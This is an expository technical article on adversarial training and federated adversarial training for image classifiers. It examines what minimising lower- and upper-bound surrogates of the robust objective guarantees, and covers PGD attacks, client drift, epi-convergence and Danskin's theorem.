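# Relaxed min-max objectives in adversarial training: what lower-bound surrogates guarantee, and how they converge across distributed clients

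## Adversarial training, federated learning and the robust objective

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give the same answer when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and the model learns from the altered input instead of the original. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed number of classes. Federated learning trains a single model on data that stays on many separate machines, such as phones or hospital servers. Training a tamper-resistant model without pooling private data requires both methods. This is difficult because the most damaging change usually takes too much computation to find exactly, and because machines that train separately on different data produce conflicting updates to the shared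 model.

### The worst-case loss

An *adversarial example* is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is nearly identical to one the model classifies correctly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a perturbation too small for people to notice could change a network's prediction on a test image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each of its n coordinates by a weight and summing the results. If every coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. This increase grows with n, although no coordinate moves by more than ε, and even a small photograph has thousands of coordinates.

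The effect appears even in untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that a single gradient step on the input flips the output with probability at least 0.95. When most of the input's coordinates are well away from zero, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The proof requires constant depth and a smooth activation function, but they conjecture that similar ideas would cover the ReLU, a widely used non-smooth activation function described below.

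A precise account needs a limit on the change. Write x for the input, y for its correct class and θ for the model's parameters. The *perturbation ball* of radius ε around x is the set

$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255, so each colour value may shift by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and some work uses Euclidean distance instead.

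A classifier produces a score $z_j$ for each class $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. *Cross-entropy* is the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is 0.11 when the correct class has probability 0.9, 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at probability 0.01. *Classification error* is 1 if the highest-scoring class is wrong and 0 otherwise. Users care about error, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training uses cross-entropy.

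The *worst-case loss* on an example is the largest loss over its ball, and the *robust objective* is the average of the worst-case loss over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the problem of minimising it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} \ell(\theta;\, x', y)\Big].$$

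The search inside the brackets is the *inner maximisation*, which attacks a fixed model. The outer minimisation trains the model against the result. The formula is attractive because a low enough worst-case loss guarantees correct classification under every perturbation in the ball, including those that no existing attack would find. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct class keeps more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation in it can cause an error.

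The *robust error* is the share of examples that the model misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation, and robust accuracy is the remainder. Robust error can be much higher than ordinary error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a one-layer linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after perturbations of ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

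### Searching for the worst perturbation

For logistic regression, the inner maximisation has an exact solution because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. A neural network stacks many such sums with nonlinear functions between them, which makes its loss non-concave in the input. The loss can have many local maxima inside the ball, and an ascent method started from one point may stop at a low one.

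Exact verification requires working through cases. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A solver can fix each unit as active or inactive and solve the remaining linear problem, but n units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Their solver handled networks of 300 units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, largely because it could work without fixing many of the units as active or inactive.

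Newer solvers target image classifiers, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. Each competition instance consists of a network, a property (for example, that no perturbation within ε changes an image's class) and a timeout. The rules give an example of 100 instances with a timeout of 3.6 minutes each. With that timeout, verifying the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, one after another, could take 125 days, and the network's parameters change after every batch. Training also needs the point of highest loss, whereas a verifier determines only whether a misclassified point exists.

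Training therefore relies on a cheaper, approximate search. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which in this setting climbs despite its name, starts at x or at a random point in the ball and repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta;\, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises in each coordinate. The sign function keeps only the direction, and a is the step size. The projection Π returns any point outside the ball to it, here by clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step from x with a = ε. It needs little computation, but a model trained only against single-step attacks can fail against attacks that take more steps.

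In a logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and no constant term, the input x = (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its correct class is the positive one, so the model classifies it correctly, with a loss of log(1 + e^−0.8), about 0.37. The gradient with respect to the input is roughly (−0.62, 0.31), so the loss increases when the first coordinate falls or the second rises. With ε = 0.3, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves each coordinate by 0.3, to (0.2, 0.5). The score is then −0.1, so the model misclassifies the input, and the loss is 0.74. PGD with step size 0.2 needs two steps to reach the same point. The first leads to (0.3, 0.4), with a loss of 0.60. The second leads to (0.1, 0.6), which is outside the ε-ball around x, and the projection returns it to (0.2, 0.5). The two methods agree because the signs of the gradient never change in a linear model. In a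 neural network the signs change as the input moves, so PGD's extra steps can find points that FGSM misses.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly equal loss and no outliers. They concluded that gradient methods can handle the inner problem in practice, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that direct gradient-based maximisation often returns suboptimal solutions and that the number of steps it needs varies from one image to the next.

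An attack returns some point in the ball, so the loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. If the attack finds a misclassified point, the model is not robust on that example, but such a point may exist even if the attack fails to find it. Accuracy under any attack is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to reduce the overstatement. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an example as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between class scores, which still has a usable gradient when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. FAB searches for the smallest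 perturbation that changes the class, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 66.9% to 26.93% for another defence on the same images.

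AutoAttack is still a common test of robustness; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, applies it to 1,024 images per model. Croce and Hein called it a minimal test, and later work supports this. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) assembled sets of attacks automatically and obtained a stronger evaluation than the best then known for 29 of 45 leading defences. Liang and colleagues found that AutoAttack's default step limit usually stops its gradient searches too early.

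Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one model that classifies handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. Croce and Hein give only an upper bound for the CIFAR-10 models in the same comparison.

### Training on data that stays with its owners

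So far one machine has held all the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for cases where that is undesirable, with mobile phones chiefly in mind. Participants, or *clients*, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), works in *communication rounds*. The server sends the current parameters to a random selection of clients. Each of these trains on its own data for a set number of *local epochs*, meaning full passes over that data, and returns its new parameters $\theta_k$. The server then averages them, weighting each client by its number of examples. With all K clients taking part,

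$$\theta^{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\theta_k^{t},$$

where client k holds $N_k$ of the N examples. If every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, this average equals one gradient step on the pooled data. Further local steps break the equality. They are worth taking because communication, rather than computation, is the main cost when the clients are phones.

How well this works depends on how the data are distributed across clients. A phone holds its owner's photographs, which are not a random sample of everyone's, and the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Such data are *non-identically distributed*, or non-IID. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting handwritten digits by label and dividing them among 100 clients so that most held only two different digits. With five local epochs in batches of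 ten, their convolutional network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 on the sorted data. When each client's data formed a single batch, extra local work slowed training on the sorted data, which took 1,000 rounds with five local epochs and 483 with one gradient step per round.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) attributes such slowdowns to *client drift*, which occurs because each client's local steps move toward the optimum of its own loss, and the average of those optima may not be the optimum of the average loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two clients with equal amounts of data have losses θ² and 9(θ − 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.9, where it is 0.45. If both clients train to their own optima, 0 and 1, the server averages these to 0.5, where the loss is 1.25. The next round starts and ends at 0.5. Smaller local steps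 reduce the drift but slow training. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients.

The usual measure of client drift is the distance $\|\theta_k-\theta_s\|_2$ between a client's locally trained parameters $\theta_k$ and the averaged global parameters $\theta_s$. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also uses this measure. In the example, the drift is 0.5 for both clients. Drift measures disagreement, which does not necessarily mean the average is wrong. If the second loss had been (θ − 1)², the drift would still be 0.5 and the average would be exactly right.

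*Federated adversarial training* (FAT) combines the two procedures. In *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), each client perturbs part of every batch with PGD, trains on the mixture of perturbed and original examples, and sends its update to the server for averaging. With CIFAR-10 split evenly among 51 clients, accuracy under PGD was 35.59%, compared with 38.58% for centralised training. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, describes a version that uses FGSM because clients often have little computing power.

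None of these methods minimises the robust objective. The loss PGD finds is at or below the worst case, and including the original examples lowers the total further, since an unperturbed input is also a point in the ball. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that perturbations computed on separate clients drive the local models further apart. To counter this, they deliberately change the objective again, giving high-loss clients less weight. A *surrogate objective* is a function that training minimises in place of the robust objective, and the *gap* is the difference between the two at the same parameters. A small gap at the start of training does not guarantee a small gap later, because training moves the parameters to wherever the surrogate is low, which may be where the gap is large.

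## What minimising a lower or upper bound guarantees

Let R(θ) be the robust objective at parameters θ and S(θ) the surrogate. Training returns parameters θ̂ where S is low, but the user cares about R, so we compare R(θ̂) with R(θ*), where θ* is a minimiser of R. Every guarantee here follows from inequalities between R and S, so the model need not be a neural network.

### A lower bound with an unknown gap

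Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the robust objective (Mao, Müller et al., 2023, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*). Suppose we know only that the surrogate S is at most the robust objective R everywhere. Model A has R = 0.3 and S = 0.3, and model B has R = 2.0 and S = 0.1. Minimising S selects B, although its R is more than six times A's. B would still be selected if its R were 200, so S ≤ R alone does not limit how large the selected model's robust objective can be.

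Models like B occur in practice, for instance when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and PGD returns a harmless perturbation. Minimising S also makes the error larger than it would be by chance, since a badly failed attack can make S low.

The minimum of a lower bound S limits how low the robust objective R can go. Because S ≤ R at every θ, the minimum of S is at most R(θ*). If the minimum of S were 1.2, no parameter setting of that architecture could have a robust objective below 1.2. Establishing this requires the global minimum of S, and there is rarely proof that training a neural network has reached it.

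### A gap of at most g

Now suppose that S ≤ R ≤ S + g at every θ, for some known number g. If θ̂ minimises S, then

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\; S(\hat\theta)+g\;\le\; S(\theta^*)+g\;\le\; R(\theta^*)+g.$$

The left inequality is the bound on the gap, the middle one holds because θ̂ minimises S, and the right one holds because S never exceeds R. Minimising the surrogate therefore gives a model whose R is at most g above the minimum. This bound can't be tightened in general. If two models both minimise S at 0.3, but one has R = 0.3 and the other has R = 0.3 + g, training may return the second.

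Real training stops early or gets stuck. If S(θ̂) exceeds the smallest value of S by at most η, the middle inequality picks up an extra η, and

$$R(\hat\theta)\le R(\theta^*)+g+\eta.$$

The proof uses less than it assumes. It needs the gap to be small only at θ̂, and a large gap at parameters that training never returns does no harm. Keeping track of the gap G(θ) = R(θ) − S(θ) at both points gives a sharper version:

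$$R(\hat\theta)\le R(\theta^*)+G(\hat\theta)-G(\theta^*)+\eta.$$

A constant gap between the surrogate and R does not change the minimisers, so a surrogate that lies exactly 5 below R everywhere is minimised by the same parameters as R, even if it estimates the loss poorly. Minimising the surrogate gives a worse model only if the gap is wider at the returned parameters than at the best ones, as with models A and B, where the gap is 1.9 at B and zero at A.

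A verifier can sometimes bound the gap at θ̂ after training. For the digit classifier that Croce and Hein discuss, comparing the verified accuracy with the accuracy under attack shows that the attack understates the robust error by at most 0.64 percentage points. This bound is on error rather than cross-entropy, and it gives no information about η.

### A gap proportional to the loss

Some surrogates underestimate a large loss by more than a small one, and no single g covers them. Suppose instead that cR ≤ S ≤ R everywhere, with 0 < c ≤ 1 and R never negative. If θ̂ minimises S, then

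$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{S(\hat\theta)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{S(\theta^*)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{R(\theta^*)}{c}.$$

The returned model's robust objective is at most 1/c times the best possible value, R(θ*). With an optimisation error of η, the bound becomes (R(θ*) + η)/c.

For c = 0.8, the factor 1/c is 1.25. If the best robust objective is 0.04, the returned model's is at most 0.05, whereas an additive guarantee with g = 0.1 would allow 0.14. If the best is 2, the factor allows 2.5 and the additive guarantee allows only 2.1. The multiplicative guarantee is therefore more useful when a nearly perfect model exists. If some model has R = 0, every exact minimiser of S also has R = 0. For models A and B, S is a twentieth of R at B, so c can be at most 0.05. With c = 0.05, the bound is 0.3/0.05 = 6, which is true but too loose to be useful.

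Multiplying S by a positive constant leaves its minimisers unchanged, so a surrogate that satisfies cR ≤ S ≤ CR for some larger C has the guarantee with factor C/c, even if it sometimes exceeds R. Such constants arise when training reweights clients by bounded factors, as the slack objective does. They do not give an additive guarantee by themselves, because the gap can be as large as (1 − c)R and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

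### Upper bounds certify, but may choose badly

Let U be a surrogate with U ≥ R everywhere. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes defences that construct such bounds in a form that can be evaluated and optimised efficiently. U(θ̂) is a *certificate*. If it is 0.2, the average worst-case loss is at most 0.2, whatever attack is used. The certificate holds even if training stopped far from a minimum, so it needs no η.

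Minimising an upper bound U on the robust objective R does not guarantee that the resulting model θ̂ is close to the best one. Suppose model C has R = 0.1 and U = 1.5, and model D has R = 0.9 and U = 1.0. Minimising U selects D. The bound correctly certifies that D's robust objective is at most 1.0, but C's robust objective is one ninth of D's.

Mao and colleagues describe a small two-class network that is robust over an input region, though an upper bound is too loose to show this. The wrong class's score minus the right class's score is at most −0.3 across the region, so the network classifies every point in it correctly. Interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer, gives an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^d) for a score difference d, so the worst-case loss is 0.55 and its upper bound is 1.04. A worst-case loss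 below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees correct classification, but the upper bound is above that threshold. Training on the bound would keep changing the network even though it is already robust on this input.

Near-optimality again requires a limit on the gap. If R ≤ U ≤ R + g and θ̂ minimises U to within η, then

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;U(\hat\theta)\;\le\;U(\theta^*)+\eta\;\le\;R(\theta^*)+g+\eta.$$

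The result matches the one for lower bounds, but this proof uses the gap at θ* rather than at θ̂. A user can run a verifier on the returned network θ̂, but nobody has θ*, so a tight upper bound at θ̂ is no evidence that training chose well.

A lower and an upper bound together can settle the matter, because

$$\min S\;\le\;R(\theta^*)\;\le\;R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;U(\hat\theta).$$

If the minimum of S is 0.25 and the certificate is 0.4, then the loss of θ̂ is within 0.15 of the best model's, regardless of how θ̂ was trained. The obstacle is again computing the global minimum of S.

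A bound computed on training examples also covers only those examples. Yin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, that reached about 96% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images. For losses between 0 and B and n independent training examples, they give a standard bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in a class:

$$R_{\text{new}}\;\le\;R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\mathfrak R+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

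Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected worst-case loss on new data, and the *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak R$ measures how closely the class's worst-case losses can track random signs. With B = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the final term is 0.018, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the complexity term. Yin and colleagues proved that, for two-class linear models, an adversary never reduces this complexity. Even minimising R exactly on the training data therefore leaves a second gap, between the loss on training data and the loss on new data, whichever surrogate is used.

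### When tightening the surrogate recovers the goal

A surrogate with a fixed gap to R leaves a possible error of fixed size. One can instead use a sequence of surrogates S₁, S₂, … that tightens, meaning that it approaches R. For example, take a list of perturbations that eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of the ball, and let S_k be the average, over the data, of the highest loss among the first k perturbations. Each S_k is a lower bound on R, the sequence never decreases, and if the loss is continuous, S_k(θ) converges to R(θ) at every θ. For images, the list would be far too long to use.

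Whether the minimisers of S_k then approach those of R depends on a form of convergence designed for minimisation. The *epigraph* of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. The functions S_k *epi-converge* to R when the epigraph of R is a closed set and, from every fixed point, the distance to the epigraph of S_k tends to the distance to the epigraph of R. Royset (2020), in *Set-Convergence and Its Application*, gives an equivalent test with two conditions:

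- for every θ and every sequence θ_k that tends to θ, lim inf S_k(θ_k) ≥ R(θ);
- for every θ, some sequence θ_k that tends to θ has lim sup S_k(θ_k) ≤ R(θ).

The lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that a sequence approaches infinitely often. The lim inf condition prevents the surrogates from staying low where R is not. The lim sup condition prevents them from staying too high.

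Rising lower bounds pass the test if each S_k is continuous, or at least *lower semicontinuous*, which means that its value at a point never exceeds the lim inf of its values along any sequence approaching that point. The lim sup condition holds with θ_k = θ, because S_k(θ) ≤ R(θ). For the lim inf condition, let θ_k → θ. For any m and all k ≥ m, S_k(θ_k) ≥ S_m(θ_k), so the lim inf of S_k(θ_k) is at least S_m(θ) by the lower semicontinuity of S_m. Since this is true for every m and S_m(θ) rises to R(θ), the lim inf is at least R(θ).

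Rockafellar and Wets (1997), in *Variational Analysis*, the standard reference, show what follows for minimisers. Suppose θ_k minimises S_k and a subsequence of the θ_k tends to some θ̄. For rising lower bounds the argument takes one line:

$$R(\bar\theta)\;\le\;\liminf S_k(\theta_k)\;=\;\liminf\,(\min S_k)\;\le\;\min R.$$

So R attains its minimum at θ̄. *Good and Bad Optimization Models* (Royset, 2021) also states the result for near-minimisers, provided the optimisation error shrinks to zero along the sequence.

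Minimising a surrogate can give nearly the right minimiser and minimum even when the gap between the surrogate and R is large. In an example from Royset's 2020 tutorial, the goal is to minimise (x + 1)² subject to x = 0. This is the same as minimising a function R that equals 1 at x = 0 and infinity everywhere else. The penalty surrogate S_k(x) = (x + 1)² + kx² is finite everywhere, so the gap is infinite at every x other than 0. The minimum of S_k is k/(k + 1), at x = −1/(k + 1). At k = 99, the minimum is 0.99 and the minimiser is −0.01, close to the true values of 1 and 0.

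Small errors in a constraint, by contrast, can move the minimiser far from the true one. Royset also considers minimising −x subject to (x − 1)²(x + 1) ≤ 0. The allowed points are x = 1 and all x ≤ −1, so the minimiser is 1. Adding 1/k to the left-hand side changes the constraint function by only 1/k everywhere, but it excludes x = 1, and the minimiser jumps to just below −1 however large k is. Subtracting 1/k enlarges the allowed set. The problem then approaches the true one from below, and its minimiser tends to 1 (it is about 1.05 at k = 200). Training for ordinary accuracy subject to a cap on an upper bound for the robust objective would carry the same risk, since a slightly loose bound could exclude the best model.

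The lower bounds also have to rise at each θ, and converging is not enough. On the interval from 0 to 1, let R(θ) = 2 − θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, and let

$$S_k(\theta)=2-\theta-1.5\,\max(0,\,1-|k\theta-1|),\qquad k\ge 2.$$

Each S_k equals R except in a narrow trough centred on 1/k. The trough moves left as k grows, and once it has passed a given θ, S_k(θ) = R(θ) for all later k. But S_k is lowest at 1/k, so its minimisers tend to 0, the worst point in the interval. Running PGD for more steps carries a similar risk, because a longer run can end at a lower loss than a shorter one. Keeping the highest-loss point found so far stops the sequence from decreasing for a given starting point, though its limit may still lie below R.

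### Minimisers that run off to infinity

The result about limits of minimisers is empty if the minimisers have no limit. Take

$$S_k(\theta)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\,k+1-|\theta|)\big).$$

This function is 1 for |θ| ≤ k and 0 for |θ| ≥ k + 1. Any fixed θ satisfies |θ| ≤ k once k is large enough, so S_k rises pointwise to the constant R = 1. But the minimum of S_k is 0 for every k, attained where |θ| ≥ k + 1, so the minimum values do not converge to the minimum of R.

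A small change makes the minimisers bad as well. Let R dip to 0.5 at θ = 0 and equal 1 for |θ| ≥ 1, and cap each S_k at R. The surrogates still rise to R, but their minimisers keep moving outward through parameters where R = 1, twice its minimum. Rockafellar and Wets give a similar example with max(x/k, −1), which epi-converges to 0 while its minimum stays at −1. They attribute the failure to unbounded level sets, where a level set is the set of points at which a function lies below a given value. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) assumes bounded level sets when it uses epi-convergence to compare minimum values in a related learning problem.

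Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption automatically. If a network classifies every perturbed training input correctly, multiplying its final-layer weights by a constant above 1 lowers the cross-entropy, so no finite parameter setting attains the minimum. A common remedy is *weight decay*, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the objective for some λ > 0. If θ_k minimises S_k + λ‖θ‖² and the losses are never negative, then

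$$\lambda\|\theta_k\|^2\;\le\;S_k(\theta_k)+\lambda\|\theta_k\|^2\;\le\;S_k(0)\;\le\;R(0).$$

A ten-class network with all parameters at zero gives every class probability 0.1, so R(0) = log 10, about 2.3. With λ = 0.0005, every minimiser lies within distance 68 of the origin, so the sequence of minimisers has a convergent subsequence. The limit of that subsequence minimises R + λ‖θ‖² rather than R.

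Bounding the parameters also allows the use of Dini's theorem. On a closed, bounded set, continuous lower bounds that increase pointwise to a continuous R converge uniformly, so the largest gap over the set, g_k, shrinks to zero. The additive guarantee applies at each stage k with g = g_k. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't determine how large k must be for a given gap.

### Close values, different gradients

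All these guarantees concern global minimisers or points nearly as good, but gradient-based training typically reaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. Two functions with almost equal values can have very different stationary points.

Let R(θ) = θ², whose only stationary point is its minimum at 0, and subtract a small, fast oscillation:

$$S(\theta)=\theta^2-0.01+0.01\sin(1000\,\theta).$$

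S lies below R by at most 0.02, so the global minimiser of S has a robust objective within 0.02 of the best. But the slope of S is 2θ + 10 cos(1000θ). The oscillation adds up to 10 to the slope because differentiation multiplies its height by its frequency, and it can cancel the slope of R wherever |θ| ≤ 5. S has about 1,600 local minima in that range. Gradient descent with small steps from θ = 4.9 stops almost immediately, at a point where R is about 24. The additive guarantee still holds there, but it has no practical value because η is also about 24.

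Tightening the surrogate does not necessarily remove its false minima. Even when the oscillation's height shrinks to zero, so that S converges uniformly to R, the false minima remain if the frequency grows fast enough. Epi-convergence even allows the oscillation to keep its full height. A lecture chapter, *Global minimization*, considers sin(x/ε) + x² + 1, which epi-converges to x² as ε shrinks. Its local minimisers come to fill the line, while x² has only one. *Consistent Approximations to Impulsive Optimal Control Problems* (2016) states more generally that epi-convergence alone cannot guarantee that stationary points of the approximations converge to a stationary point of the true problem.

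A limit on curvature does connect values to gradients. Suppose the gap G lies between 0 and g everywhere, and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A downhill step of length ‖∇G‖/L would then lower G by at least ‖∇G‖²/(2L). Since G cannot fall by more than g,

$$\|\nabla R-\nabla S\|=\|\nabla G\|\le\sqrt{2Lg}.$$

In the example, L = 10,000 and g = 0.02, which allows a gradient difference of up to 20, although the actual maximum is 10. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 at the same curvature would require a gap of at most 0.0000005. A gap small enough for comparing global minima can therefore be far too large for comparing stationary points.

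The robust objective is built from maxima, so it has a kink wherever the worst perturbation switches from one point to another. At a kink, *subgradients* replace the gradient. For |x| at 0, they are all the slopes from −1 to 1. A point is stationary if zero is among its subgradients. Royset (2024), in *Variational Analysis of a Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization Problem*, calls approximations *consistent* when the functions epi-converge and the graphs of their optimality conditions converge as sets. Limits of approximately stationary points then satisfy the true optimality condition. *Consistent Approximations in Composite Optimization* (2022) gives a version for smooth surrogates of a kinked function. Along any convergent sequence of parameters, the surrogate's values must converge to the true value at the limit, and its gradients must stay bounded and approach only subgradients of the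 true function there. If the surrogate's gradient is zero all along the sequence, the limit is therefore a stationary point of the true function.

This problem mostly does not arise for convex functions, because epi-convergence also makes their subgradients converge. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, and a convergence theorem for S usually guarantees only a stationary point, so drawing any conclusion about R from such a theorem requires a separate argument.

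What a surrogate guarantees therefore depends on which side of R it lies on, how large the gap is, and whether the gap vanishes uniformly as the surrogate tightens. For training with PGD, we know only that the surrogate lies below R. The size of the gap depends on the network, and extra PGD steps may close it at some parameters but not at others.

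## Estimating the worst case with an attack

Training with PGD minimises the loss at the perturbation the search returns, a lower-bound surrogate for the worst-case loss. If the attack keeps the highest-loss point it has found, extra steps and restarts can raise this estimate but not lower it.

### More steps and more restarts

The estimate can keep changing as the attack runs longer. For a digit classifier with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under one PGD run of 40 steps and 91.8% under one run of 100. With 20 random starts, accuracy fell to 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100. The last attack used 50 times as many steps in total as the first and gave an accuracy 3.9 percentage points lower.

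During training they used one start per example, reasoning that the next epoch would supply another. But the parameters change between epochs, so the starts from successive epochs are not equivalent to one longer search.

For a general network, no finite number of attack steps bounds the gap between the loss the attack finds and the worst-case loss. Suppose an attack has visited N points and returned a loss of 0.4. ReLU units can build a spike, a function that is zero outside a small cube and arbitrarily high at the cube's centre. Adding such a spike to a wrong class's score, in a cube that contains none of the N points, leaves the scores and gradients at every visited point unchanged. The attack therefore follows the same path and again returns 0.4, but the worst-case loss could now be 4 or 400, depending on the spike's height.

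In high dimensions, random starts do little to help an attack find a small region of high loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a cube half as wide as the ball fills only 2^−3072 of its volume, or about one part in 10^925. If the high loss is confined to such a cube, a hundred thousand random starts would almost certainly all miss it. The search could still step into the cube later, but the gradients outside would not direct it there.

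If the loss is known to change by at most L per unit of distance, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, then evaluating x alone bounds the gap by Lε. Halving that bound requires trying 2^3072 points, since every part of the ball must lie within ε/2 of one of them. Cevher (2023) notes in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* that constraining L exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, although the layers' weights give an upper bound on it.

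### Danskin's theorem

Training also requires knowing how the worst-case loss changes with the parameters θ. Danskin's theorem (1966) lets us compute this without differentiating through the search for the worst perturbation, even though that perturbation changes with θ.

For one example (x, y), write the worst-case loss as

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\ell(\theta;x',y),$$

and let M(θ) be the set of all perturbed inputs that attain the maximum. The theorem assumes that the ball is closed and bounded, that ℓ is continuous, and that ℓ has a gradient in θ which varies continuously with θ and x′ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and

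$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{x'\in M(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x',y).$$

If M(θ) contains a single point, φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that point. Training can then find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take a normal gradient step. If M(θ) contains several points, the slope of φ in direction h depends on all of them.

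ReLU units violate the theorem's smoothness assumption by putting kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues ignore the kinks because they occupy zero volume, so training should never land exactly on one. Liang and colleagues use a more general version of the theorem that covers non-smooth losses. This version still requires an exactly optimal perturbation, which an attack on a neural network may not find. Liang and colleagues show that a suboptimal perturbation can produce an update of zero, which stops gradient descent at a point where the worst-case loss could still fall.

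The second violation is that PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues respond by shrinking the ball to a region where the local maximum is the highest point and applying the theorem there. This argument covers only an adversary confined to that region, which changes with every update, and the loss at a perturbation outside it may rise in the meantime. They also report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, but they measured it with PGD, so it is the surrogate loss rather than the robust objective.

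### Why one maximiser is not enough

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem, and it became the usual justification for adversarial training. According to the corollary, for any single maximiser where the gradient g of the loss is not zero, −g is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss.

The claim is false. Their proof puts h = g into the theorem and obtains φ′(θ; g) ≥ ‖g‖² > 0, so moving along g raises the worst-case loss. They conclude that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference works for a differentiable function, but the slope in Danskin's theorem is one-sided, and at a kink the function can rise in both directions. For −g the theorem gives

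$$\varphi'(\theta;-g)=\max_{x'\in M(\theta)}\big(-g\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x',y)\big).$$

The chosen maximiser contributes −‖g‖². If the gradient at another maximiser makes an obtuse angle with g, that maximiser contributes a positive number, so the maximum is positive.

Cevher's lecture gives a simple example, the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but moving θ against that gradient, in the direction −1, raises |θ|. No direction lowers |θ|, because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

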